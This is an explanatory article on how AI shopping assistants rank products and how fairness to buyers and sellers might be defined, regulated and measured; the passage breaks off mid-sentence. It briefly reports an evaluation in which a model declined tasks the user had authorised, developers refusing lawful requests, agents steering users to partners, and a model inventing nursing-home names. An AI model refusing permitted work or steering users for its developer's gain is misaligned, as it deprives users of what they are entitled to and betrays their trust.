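# Fair comparative judgment by AI systems acting as market intermediaries

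## How an AI system arrives at a product recommendation

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between buyers and sellers and selects, ranks or describes what the sellers offer. ChatGPT plays this role when someone asks it which headphones to buy, as does the assistant in Amazon's shop. The developer is the company that makes and runs the system, and a seller is any firm whose product, service or brand the system ranks. Ranking includes the order of the offers, which ones the answer omits, which one it labels "best" and how much space each receives. These choices affect which offers buyers see and how much business sellers get, so researchers and regulators have begun to ask whether AI intermediaries compare offers fairly. Answering that question requires knowing how the system arrives at a recommendation and who can influence it along the way.

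### The main assistants and their use

OpenAI's ChatGPT shows a row of products, with pictures, details and links, when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. A slower mode called shopping research first asks about the user's needs and then compiles a buyer's guide. When OpenAI launched this mode in November 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Shopping Research Assistant In ChatGPT* called it a response to the shopping features in Gemini, Google's chatbot, and in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Google also puts generated summaries, called AI Overviews, in many ordinary search results. By November 2025 it also had an "agentic checkout" (Fortune, 2025), meaning one in which an AI system carries out a task, such as filling in a store's order form, instead of only answering as a plain chatbot would.

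Amazon's assistant, formerly called Rufus and now Alexa for Shopping, compares products, fills carts and makes routine purchases. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Shop Direct programme also lists more than 100 million products that Amazon does not host, from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me feature buys some of them at the user's request. In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, an agent that researches products and buys them once the user approves.

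Product advice makes up a small share of what people ask these systems, but the total is large. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, from 2025, product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,035 American adults in which 63.1% had used AI for product research, up from 49% a year earlier, and a third did so at least weekly.

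Figures for AI use during the 2026 Thanksgiving sales depend heavily on the question asked. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their shopping that week with AI. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reaches its higher figure by counting everyone who used AI to choose. Website visits are easier to count than shopping habits. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) records 91% more visits to American retail sites from AI tools on Cyber Monday than a year before, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from elsewhere. The higher purchase rate does not prove that AI advice persuades people, because someone who clicks through from a chatbot has often finished comparing and is ready to buy.

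### From a question to a shortlist

Suppose a user types "which headphones under €150?" into one of these assistants. A large language model handles the question. Its developer first trained it on an enormous body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues, then trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The first stage also gave the model a good deal of knowledge, so it can name several headphone makers and describe their reputations without looking anything up. That knowledge reflects how often and how favourably the training text mentioned each brand, and it includes nothing about firms that entered the market after the developer collected the text.

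Before the user's four words, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automated purchasing, includes an example written for an experiment. According to this prompt, the model is a personal shopping agent, the user has handed over the purchase, and stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. A few sentences like these change what the system does with the same question, and a developer could just as easily write them to favour a particular seller.

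The assistant may also use what it has saved about the user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a user who has said they dislike clowns and so may not see clown outfits among the dog costumes. According to the page, ChatGPT also gives price more weight when the user states a budget. Our headphone buyer has stated only a budget, so the system must decide whether sound, comfort or battery life matters most among the models under €150, unless it asks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 82% of the ChatGPT answers that named a product also asked the user a question, as did more than 90% of Gemini's. But these answers already named products, so the system had ranked them before the user could reply.

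In the next step, web retrieval, the system searches the web and gives the model text from the results before it answers. Some systems often skip this step. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave three models shopping questions from the Italian market, with search available. Google's model searched in only 44% of cases, compared with 98% for OpenAI's and 100% for the model from Perplexity, an AI search company. When the models did not search, they answered from stored knowledge alone.

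Even when the system does search, the model writes the query before it has seen any web pages. If the query for our buyer is "best headphones under €150 Sony JBL", the two brand names came from the training data, because the user mentioned neither. The search results will then over-represent pages about those brands. Monaco and colleagues treat this as one of the ways a well-known brand gets ahead of an unknown one.

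The system retrieves two kinds of material, the first of which is web pages, including reviews, forum threads, manufacturers' sites and shops. Sellers can rewrite their own pages so that AI systems are more likely to cite or recommend them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. The AI developer also influences what the system can retrieve by choosing which publishers to make deals with. OpenAI and Google, for instance, both have agreements that give them real-time access to the discussion site Reddit.

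AI systems also get product information from feeds, which are files in which sellers list their goods with current prices and descriptions. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Target, Sephora, Best Buy and The Home Depot among the retailers that have connected their catalogues. Shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify are included automatically. A small shop on another platform has to apply for a direct feed or rely on search to find its pages, where the price may be out of date.

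The system then cites only a few of the pages it finds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real product questions to ChatGPT through its API, the programming interface that software developers use. On average, the search returned 37 pages per question and the answer cited three. A citation does not prove that the page shaped the recommendation, and an uncited page may have influenced it.

Only part of the method for ranking the remaining products is public. OpenAI's help page lists three inputs to the choice of products: data and other content from sellers and third parties, what the model produced before it looked at any new search results, and OpenAI's own safety standards and product policies. The page doesn't give their weights, but the second input confirms that the model's stored knowledge still affects the choice after a search. The developer can also build a preference into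 the model through training. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 mini model to read trusted sites for shopping research, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reports the company as saying that experiences shared on Reddit may count as more trustworthy than paid marketing. That preference is the developer's decision, though many shoppers would agree with it, and it helps the headphones that Reddit users like to discuss.

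After the user picks a product, ChatGPT may then rank the merchants that sell it, considering availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller. The price in the first answer is usually the top-ranked merchant's, which may not be the lowest. Advertisers also have an interest in the order, but OpenAI states that product results are not ads, that its partnerships do not influence them and that ads appear separately.

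Last, the model writes the answer. It may shorten the sellers' titles and descriptions, summarise reviews and attach labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI says this label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, so the product need not be the cheapest. OpenAI does not verify the reviews or guarantee the labels.

### Assistance and delegation

Once the buyer has a shortlist, either the buyer or the AI chooses from it. Guo and colleagues call the first case assistance and the second delegation. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models assistance as a two-step decision in which the AI filters the retailer's range and the customer buys from what remains. Under delegation, the AI chooses with or without the buyer's final approval. One service can offer both.

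Asking the user for approval does not by itself turn delegation into assistance. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan, lets the company's agents pay for goods. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. If the agent chose the product, the user is approving one offer and may never have seen the others. OpenAI expects users to hand over more of the process in time.

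Few consumers let AI agents buy for them yet. Agents placed well under 1% of Black Friday orders, according to Manic. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January, no more than 11% were willing to let AI decide a purchase in any category, while 28% would let it narrow the choice of personal electronics. But agent orders are growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders across the merchants that use its services and finds 197 times as many from agents as in the 2025 peak season. In the week to 29 November, Meta's Muse placed 53% of these agent orders, xAI's Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18% and Google 2%. Agent orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. In about four in five agent orders, the agent clicked and typed through the store's ordinary web pages as a customer would. The rest used a commerce protocol, a technical standard through which the store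 hands its checkout to the agent.

When a shopper delegates a purchase, the agent buys whatever it ranks first, so any bias in its ranking carries over into the purchase. When the AI only assists, the shopper can correct a bad ranking, but an accurate one can still lead them to a bad purchase. Guo and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of a platform that hosts an expensive, high-quality product and a cheap, poor one, while a middling product is on sale elsewhere. A shopper who used to choose the best product over the poor one now receives a shortlist of the best and the middling, in the correct order. Beside the middling product, the best one's extra price stands out more than its extra quality. The shopper switches to the middling product and gives up quality worth more to them than the money they save, even though the best product has become cheaper. The model assumes that the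 AI knows exactly how much each shopper would pay for quality, which no real assistant does, and it has not been tested on real shoppers.

### A short answer compared with a page of links

Shops and search engines steered buyers through ranking, filters and sponsored placement long before chatbots did. But on a search page or comparison site, a headphone buyer can still scroll down, sort by price, open five tabs and notice that the tenth offer has the longer warranty. An assistant sorts the offers before the buyer sees anything, and the buyer cannot scroll down to find the ones it leaves out. In the consumer apps that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined, ChatGPT and Gemini answers with sources showed a median of three websites, and AI Overviews showed five. A spoken answer has even less room, since few people will listen to a list of ten headphones.

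Unlike a list of links, the assistant also gives reasons. When it calls a product "the best choice for commuting", it tells the buyer what to care about as well as what to buy. Assistants differ greatly in how firmly they recommend products. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of its answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT called a product "best" in 73% of those answers, compared with 43% for Gemini. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a conversational, human-like manner affected trust and the intention to buy, and that users relied too heavily on AI advice even when it was wrong.

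A system that recommends a product in a firm tone may still give different advice the next time it is asked. The researchers asked each question three times, some hours apart. Of all the products named in any two ChatGPT answers to the same question, on average only 18% appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures understate the overlap, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Even so, headphones that ChatGPT recommends at noon may be missing from its answer by evening. A seller's exposure, the share of users' attention that its offer receives, can therefore be measured only over many answers.

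## What impartiality could mean, and to whom it is owed

Whether a seller's exposure is fair depends on what an AI intermediary owes and to whom, so measuring the exposure is not enough to judge its fairness. Researchers, lawyers and regulators use at least five conceptions of impartiality, and a ranking can satisfy one and fail another.

Suppose a commuter asks an assistant for headphones under €150 that will block out a noisy train. Four pairs fit the request. A well-known brand sells one for €140. A two-year-old company sells another, which has few reviews, for €95. The assistant's developer makes a pair that costs €135. The last pair costs €120, and its seller pays the developer a commission on every sale. Assume for now that the well-known brand's pair suits this commuter best and that the others come close.

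### Five conceptions of impartiality

Many proposals start from loyalty to the buyer, meaning that the assistant should recommend whatever serves that person best. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, whose loyal agent compares dishwashers on Bob's own criteria. By this standard, the commuter should hear about the well-known pair. Sellers have no claim of their own under this standard, so if two pairs were equally good, the assistant could name the same one every time without letting any buyer down.

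The seller of the other pair would have a complaint under a different standard, equal treatment of sellers. Under this standard, only merit, meaning how well an offer serves the user's stated need, may affect its ranking. Two equally good pairs should then receive equal exposure over many answers, and the assistant should not favor a pair just because its brand is famous, although a brand's reputation may be legitimate evidence of quality. The two standards also differ in how thoroughly the assistant must search. Suppose that checking obscure brands takes time and seldom turns up anything better. Equal treatment still requires the check, but an assistant that serves only the buyer may reasonably skip it and so never consider the two-year-old company.

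Independence requires that the intermediary's own profit play no part in motivating its ranking. The developer must ignore both the commission and the money it would make on its own pair. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an independent assistant can still be careless or wrong, and one with a financial interest can still give the right answer. Consumers used to get some protection because different firms did different jobs. An article in ProMarket points out that search engines, influencers and marketplaces were relatively separate, so a shopper could decide how much weight to give each, whereas AI shopping interfaces now combine advice with search and selling. Stopping a developer from favouring its own products would solve only part of the problem. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, note that a platform may also gain by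 steering users to an outside seller whose sales earn it more.

Some people care more about keeping the market open than about any single answer. They think the newcomer should get a fair share of the recommendations even while the well-known pair is slightly better, because a new company needs sales to collect reviews and needs reviews before assistants will recommend it. On this view, the intermediary owes this duty to new sellers and, through them, to future buyers. The drawback is that some of today's buyers get the second-best pair.

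The least demanding standard is candour, which lets the assistant favour the developer's own product or one that pays commission, provided it tells the buyer. A salesperson in a brand's own shop is partial in this way without deceiving anyone. But Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that disclosure works only when consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go. A buyer who has delegated the comparison to an assistant can do little with a warning about commissions if they can't see the options it rejected.

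### Where the conceptions conflict

Now suppose that a million commuters with the same needs ask the same question. A loyal assistant names the well-known pair a million times. Every buyer has received the best available advice, and the assistant has judged every seller by the same criteria. Yet three companies whose headphones are nearly as good have received no recommendations. Because the assistant gives only one answer, a small difference in merit decides the whole market. A shop shelf or a page of search results would have left these companies some sales, since some shoppers always pick the second or fifth item.

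The assistant could instead name the newcomer's pair in one answer out of ten. That would keep the newcomer in business, but 100,000 commuters would get slightly worse headphones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how sellers respond, which the ranking alone doesn't show. Franck and Peitz distinguish a comparison that holds prices and sellers fixed from one that lets them adjust to the new ranking rule, and they warn that the second can give the opposite result. If prices and sellers stay fixed, giving the newcomer a share only harms buyers. But if the newcomer's survival forces the well-known brand to cut its price from €140 to €110, later buyers gain far more than the 100,000 lost.

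When the buyer still makes the choice, the assistant can ease the conflict by being candid. It can put the well-known pair first and add that a cheaper pair from a new company has few reviews so far, and the commuter can decide whether to take the risk. When the buyer delegates the purchase, the agent buys only one pair, so trying the new company's product for that company's benefit uses the buyer's money. An agent that did this without the buyer's permission would be disloyal, even if the market as a whole benefited.

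### Merit depends on criteria and weights

So far in the example, the well-known pair has been assumed to be the best. Suppose the commuter would value it at €200 and the newcomer's pair at €170. Franck and Peitz describe a scoring rule in which an offer's score is its value to the user minus a weight times its price. With a weight of zero, the well-known pair wins by 200 to 170. With a weight of one, it scores 60 and the newcomer's pair scores 75. The newcomer's pair wins once the weight exceeds two thirds.

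That weight also determines how much the ranking favours buyers over sellers. Each euro the buyer pays is a euro the seller receives, so if the two sides count equally and all the products cost the same to make, the price cancels out and only the value of the product matters. If only buyers count, the score subtracts the full price. In the headphone example, the newcomer wins once a euro gained by a buyer counts more than three times as much as a euro gained by a seller. A ranking "purely on quality" therefore gives the seller's revenue the same weight as the buyer's money, even though it may sound neutral.

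The intermediary cannot avoid the choice by refusing to rank. Franck and Peitz reject an unordered list of everything on sale as the benchmark, because selecting and ordering offers is part of the service users want. Someone also had to make choices that the €200 figure doesn't show, including how much noise reduction matters compared with comfort and battery life, whether a repairable product deserves credit, and how much to mark down a pair with only a dozen reviews.

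The buyer has the strongest claim to make these decisions, since the buyer will wear the headphones. But the commuter has mentioned only a price limit and a noisy train, and may not know what else matters. The developer fills the gap with defaults, which can introduce bias without any explicit favouritism. For example, a developer that sells its own unusually light headphones can give more weight to lightness. Each seller would prefer the criteria on which its headphones do well.

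Lawmakers can also set the criterion for a whole sector, as the EU has tried to do for investments. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) summarises the text that negotiators agreed in 2026, under which an adviser would have to recommend the most cost-efficient product unless it could demonstrate that a more expensive one might bring the client "objectively greater benefits". In November the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against new rules for small investors, apparently this package. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members saw too much bureaucracy and too little protection. A common criterion for headphones would be even harder to agree on, because comfort, unlike much of what investors want, cannot be measured in euros. For ordinary goods it seems more practical to put the buyer's stated criteria first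 and require developers to publish the defaults their assistants use for anything the buyer hasn't specified. Outsiders could then at least check whether an assistant follows its own rules.

### When a human adviser may claim independence

Regulators have already defined independence for financial advisers. The Financial Services Authority's *Independent and restricted advice*, British guidance from 2012, required independent advice to be unbiased, unrestricted and based on a "comprehensive and fair analysis of the relevant market". The current rules, in *COBS 6.2B Describing advice services* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, require less coverage but specify the method in more detail. An independent adviser need not assess every product, but it must assess a sufficient range, with enough variety in type and issuer to represent the market.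 Its selection criteria must take account of risks, costs, complexity and its clients' characteristics, and must not produce a biased selection.

An independent adviser may belong to a company that makes investment products, but it must also consider other companies' products, and the number of its owner's products must be in proportion to the total it considers. It may not keep payments from the companies whose products it recommends. If it uses a single outside platform for most of its recommendations, it must check that the platform offers a wide enough selection, and the FCA tells it to consider the fees and commissions the platform collects. An adviser whose business model makes a proper comparison impossible must not call itself independent.

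Under British rules, only advisers who call themselves independent have to meet these conditions. Others must describe their advice as "restricted" and explain the restriction before they give it. If they are speaking to the client, they must say so aloud. When nothing in a restricted adviser's range suits the client, the adviser should recommend nothing.

Insurance has a related standard, advice "on the basis of a fair analysis". The FCA does not let a firm present its whole business as independent if its insurance advice meets this standard but its investment advice is restricted. In October 2025, EU governments were still discussing whether to ban payments, such as commissions, from product makers to insurance intermediaries who advise on an independent basis about insurance-based investments (Council of the EU, 2025).

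None of these rules covers headphones, but a shopping assistant could apply the same tests. It would have to search beyond the retailers that have connected their catalogues, limit its developer's products to a proportionate share of the candidates, and keep no commission. An assistant that recommends only from partners' catalogues would have to say so and tell users when nothing in them fits. OpenAI's statement that partnerships do not influence ChatGPT's product results resembles a claim of independence, which a British investment adviser could make only by meeting the FCA's conditions on range, selection and payments.

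### Duties of loyalty for AI agents

A legal duty of loyalty would apply to AI agents' conduct whether or not their developers advertised them as independent. This duty is modelled on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the duty exists because an agent may exploit its position instead of serving the principal. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) focuses mainly on unequal knowledge, and compares the user of a conversational agent with a patient who cannot check a doctor's judgment. Loyalty also requires more than helpfulness. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission. A service funded this way could answer every request promptly and politely while steering users towards the shops that pay it.

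More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards their users. A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first. The proposal never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks attributes this to a mismatch between the idea and the platforms, not to fiduciary thinking itself, and argues for applying such duties to AI.

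Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that build agents and those that offer them to users, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more, and would need express consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose such a duty without legislation, since an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to act, starting with health care and finance, and to limit the duty to tasks the user has delegated, which would exclude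 an assistant that only suggests headphones.

The closest American bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), is stricter in one respect, because users cannot waive its protections, even by consenting. A developer therefore could not escape them by disclosing its commissions, so the bill is incompatible with treating candour as sufficient. The draft, which the US senator Mark Warner published in June, bars an agent from acting in ways that benefit it at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. The first prohibition has a gap, because the draft defines the agent as software and its provider as a separate entity. A commission paid to the company might therefore not count as a benefit to the agent, although the other two prohibitions could still cover the harm. According to the American law firm Davis Wright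 Tremaine (2026), Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

Critics doubt that such duties can be precise enough to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts outside its authority, and a duty of loyalty cannot settle what the user meant by "good". Evidence may also be missing, because nobody can yet reliably explain an agent's reasoning, according to an analysis reported in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that lawsuits will not be enough, because users rarely see that an agent has steered them and each user loses little. They and Warner both look to the Federal Trade Commission, the American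 consumer protection agency, for enforcement. But according to the PYMNTS analysis, the Commission has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its members.

Other objections concern the effects loyalty would have if it worked. It could undermine the advertising that pays for free services, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, and push developers towards subscriptions. An agent that has learned from a person's past purchases may keep serving tastes the person no longer has. Developers may also refuse some legal requests that conflict with their own values. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats such a refusal as disloyal when it deprives the user of a benefit, and would allow an exception only for requests that break the law. Agents can also be too cautious. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test with 47 scenarios, found that a model, to avoid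 exceeding its authority, declined tasks the user had in fact authorised.

These objections are strongest when the options are close or the instructions are vague. They do little to excuse an agent that books a more expensive hotel owned by its developer's partner and hides a cheaper, better-reviewed one, which is the case Genasci Smith and colleagues have in mind. But a duty of loyalty protects only the user, so the newcomer whose headphones no agent ever considers would have no complaint under it.

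### An accurate ranking that harms some buyers

All these proposals assume that a buyer who receives an honest and accurate ranking will benefit from it. The model by Guo and colleagues provides a counterexample, in which an accurate shortlist draws a shopper away from the best product. In the model, a platform sells a high-quality product, A, and a low-quality one, C, while a mid-quality product, B, is sold elsewhere. Buyers differ in how much they would pay for an extra unit of quality, and a buyer's gain from a purchase is the value of the quality received minus the price. Without AI, buyers compare only A and C. The AI assistant knows every buyer's preferences and shows each buyer the two products that would benefit that buyer most. Sellers set their prices knowing this.

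When the buyers compare two products, they give full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, differs more in proportion, and systematically give too little weight to the other. In the model's equilibria, where no seller can gain by changing its price, price is the attribute that differs more. Whether a buyer chooses A therefore depends on how much more A costs than the other product on the screen for each unit of extra quality.

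Suppose, for example, that A, B and C have qualities of 4, 3.2 and 3, and that buyers give quality only 60% of its proper weight. The true worth of a unit of quality varies among buyers, spread evenly from €0 to €400. Without AI, the sellers in the model charge €148 for A and €55 for C. A buyer for whom a unit is worth €180 treats A's extra unit of quality over C as worth only €108. That still exceeds the €93 difference in price, so the buyer chooses A.

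The assistant then brings B into the competition, and prices fall to €102 for A, €13 for B and €6 for C. The buyer now sees A and B, with A correctly ranked first. A's extra quality is worth €144 to the buyer, but the buyer perceives it as worth only €86. That is less than the €89 price difference, so the buyer switches to B. Compared with the original purchase, the buyer saves €135 but loses quality worth €144, and so is €9 worse off. Buying A at its new price would have left the buyer €46 better off. About 4.5% of buyers lose by switching in this example, but buyers as a group gain and the platform's profit falls. Buyers as a group gain whenever the platform hosts A and C and the model has an equilibrium.

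Guo and colleagues point out that an assistant could choose a shortlist based on which purchase it would lead to, instead of showing the top two products. In the example, at the same prices, it could leave out B, the second-best product, and show A beside C, the worst. A's extra quality would then seem worth €108 to the buyer, who would choose A because it costs only €96 more. This would serve the buyer, but B's seller could fairly object that B deserved a place on merit. Loyalty to the buyer can therefore conflict with equal treatment of sellers even when the intermediary has no interest of its own and makes no errors.

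Delegation removes the buyer's mistake, because the agent picks the best product. If prices stayed fixed, no buyer could lose. But sellers adjust their prices when an agent gives quality its full weight. In the example, A's price rises to €170, while B costs €21. The agent correctly selects B for the buyer who would pay €180 per unit, but that buyer ends up €17 worse off than without AI.

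## Fairness criteria that can be calculated

To test an assistant against any of these standards, an auditor has to turn the standard into a number. The auditor measures loyalty to the buyer by how much quality the buyer loses by taking the advice, and defines equal treatment of sellers as a rule for dividing exposure among them. All the calculations use the same example, in which a commuter asks for headphones and three pairs are on sale, with merit scores of 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.50 for C. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) interpret such scores as proportions of users, so 0.90 means that 90% of the people who make this request would find the offer suitable.

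The auditor also needs to know how much attention each place in an answer receives. Researchers often use the formula 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives first place an exposure of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50. The formula comes from research on search results and may fit chatbots badly. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, argue that a chatbot's answer has no ranking over which to divide attention, because it names a few sellers and leaves everyone else out. For a real assistant, an auditor should estimate attention by experiment, such as by shuffling the offers and counting clicks. The standard weights are good enough for illustrating how the criteria work.

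### What the user loses

The simplest measure of loyalty is user regret:

regret = merit of the best offer − merit of the recommended offer

A commuter who hears about A loses nothing, one who hears about B loses 0.05, and one who hears about C loses 0.40. The auditor needs merit scores for every serious candidate, including those the assistant never mentioned, since the best offer may be among them.

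When an answer lists several offers, the user may pick the second. Singh and Joachims account for this by multiplying each offer's merit by its exposure, adding up the results, and subtracting the total from that of the best possible order. By this measure, putting B above A gives a loss of 0.018 instead of 0.05, because some users will still notice A in second place.

Regret can look small if the auditor counts only the recommendations that are easy to score. Ibrahim and Zaki asked models for nursing homes in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas and looked up the answers in the official register of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. With web search on, the homes recommended by the model gpt-5.6-terra averaged 4.44 stars out of 5, compared with 2.88 for the homes in those areas. Average regret was therefore at most 0.56 stars. But that figure covers only the 71% of recommended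 names that matched a home in the register. Some of the rest were probably real homes that were in the suburbs or had changed their names, but others did not exist. An invented name is far worse for a family than a home rated half a star below the best available.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

Regret is zero whenever the assistant names the best offer, whatever happens to the other sellers. Singh and Joachims therefore propose a criterion on the sellers' behalf, that exposure should be proportional to merit:

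exposure of A / merit of A = exposure of B / merit of B = exposure of C / merit of C

The three places have a total exposure of 2.13 and the three offers have a total merit of 2.25, so each offer is due about 0.95 units of exposure per unit of merit. A is therefore due 0.85, B 0.81 and C 0.47. If the assistant always ranks A first, B gets 0.63, which is 37% less exposure than A gets, although B is only about 6% worse.

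No single answer can correct this, because only one pair can come first. Over many answers, the assistant can alternate A and B in first place, which gives each about 0.82. Putting B first half the time lowers the average merit of the first-place pair by 0.025. Ranking A first in 56% of the answers would match the ratio of their merits exactly and reduce that loss to 0.022.

C is due 0.47, but even last place gives it 0.50, so no way of ordering the three offers makes them exactly proportional. Singh and Joachims show that such cases can arise and that adding more candidates can resolve them. An assistant can also omit offers. Leaving C out of about 7% of the answers would bring all three into proportion.

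The same formula works for groups of offers, such as a developer's own products and everyone else's. Singh and Joachims illustrate it with six job applicants, three men with an average relevance of 0.80 and three women with an average of 0.77. Ranking them strictly by relevance gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance. Giving both groups equal exposure would make the ranking less than half a percent less useful to employers. The loss is this small only because the groups are nearly equal in relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the equal-exposure rule would still produce the same ranking, with an unsuitable candidate in roughly every second place, whereas proportional exposure takes the scores into account. Singh and Joachims call their constraints "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", after terms in American discrimination law, but the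 survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) warns that their "disparate impact" does not match the legal definition.

Proportional exposure depends heavily on where the merit scale starts. Suppose a stricter reviewer takes 0.40 off every score, so that A, B and C now score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10. The regret from choosing any of them is unchanged, yet C's due share of exposure falls from 22% to under 10%. By contrast, exposure in proportion to star ratings would treat a mediocre restaurant almost as well as an excellent one, because the typical restaurant in Ibrahim and Zaki's data has 4.42 stars on Google Maps.

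The criterion also suits a list much better than a purchase. When an agent buys one pair, that pair gets all the exposure, so proportionality would require the agent to buy A for 40% of commuters, B for 38% and C for 22%. The average buyer would lose 0.108 of merit, over four times the loss from alternating A and B, and the 22% who get C would have headphones that suit only half the people who ask.

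One seller can own several offers. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adds up a seller's exposure over all its products and all users, and its default target is an equal chance for every seller. If one company makes both A and C, it collects 1.50 of the 2.13 units when A comes first and C last. Counting by product would hide this, and would also let a seller claim three shares by listing the same headphones in three colours.

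Merit scores for new companies are also less certain, and that alone can make these companies less likely to be selected. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) compares two groups with the same expected number of relevant candidates but different levels of uncertainty about which candidates are relevant. Even an established fair-ranking method selected far fewer of the relevant candidates from one group. A new company with a dozen reviews is in a similar position if the assistant moves its uncertain score towards the average.

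### Equity over many queries

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, build the passage of time into the definition. They require each offer's total attention over a series of rankings to be proportional to its total merit over the same series. Their measure of unfairness is the sum of the gaps:

unfairness = |attention of A − merit of A| + |attention of B − merit of B| + |attention of C − merit of C|

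where each term is a running total. To make the two quantities comparable, the table below expresses both as shares that add up to one in each answer, and reports the average unfairness per answer.

| How the assistant orders the offers | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Exposure of C | Merit lost in first place | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first, C always last | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.163 |
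| A and B alternate, C last | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| A first in 56% of answers, B in 44%, C last | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| All three take turns in every place | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.150 | 0.222 |

Rotating all three offers is worse than always ranking A first, both for users and by this measure of fairness to sellers, because C receives far more attention than it merits. Biega and colleagues nevertheless recommend equal attention when there is reason to suspect that the scores are biased and no reliable way to correct them. If C's score of 0.50 came from a reviewer paid by A's maker, the last row of the table might be the fairest.

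Biega and colleagues limit how much ranking quality users can lose. The system may reorder each ranking to reduce unfairness only if the new order keeps at least a minimum share of the original's quality. They calculate quality with a formula that gives extra weight to the top places. With a minimum of 98%, the assistant could swap A and B, which keeps 98.5% of the quality, but could not move C up. With a minimum of 100%, it could reorder only exact ties.

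Users ask different questions, so the totals must also cover multiple queries. *What's in a Query* (2025) argues for this because attention falls down a ranking at a different rate from relevance, which makes the two hard to match within one ranking. Extra exposure on questions about running could then make up for what B loses on questions about commuting. This balance can be misleading, though, if the extra exposure comes from questions where buyers rarely spend money. The sum also hides which sellers bear the unfairness, since one seller with a large deficit can add as much to it as ten with small ones.

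*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes a milder criterion, that offers of comparable relevance should receive comparable exposure. This is still stricter than ranking by merit, a rule that A-first always satisfies, and it prevents a slight early lead from growing through popularity alone. To apply it, someone has to decide whether relevance scores such as 0.85 and 0.90 are comparable.

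Researchers have begun to measure exposure in the retrieval step that supplies a language model with documents. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) examines a method that randomly varies the order of relevant documents to give them all equal exposure. Women, the protected group in this case, still received a low share of the exposure. Rankers built with the group's share as a target came closer to parity. Treating each document equally therefore does not guarantee an equal result for each group, and the same would apply to large and small sellers.

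### Changing only the name

All the exposure criteria depend on merit scores, which an auditor may not have. A name-swap test avoids them by comparing an offer with itself. The auditor changes the brand on a page, leaves everything else alone and calculates:

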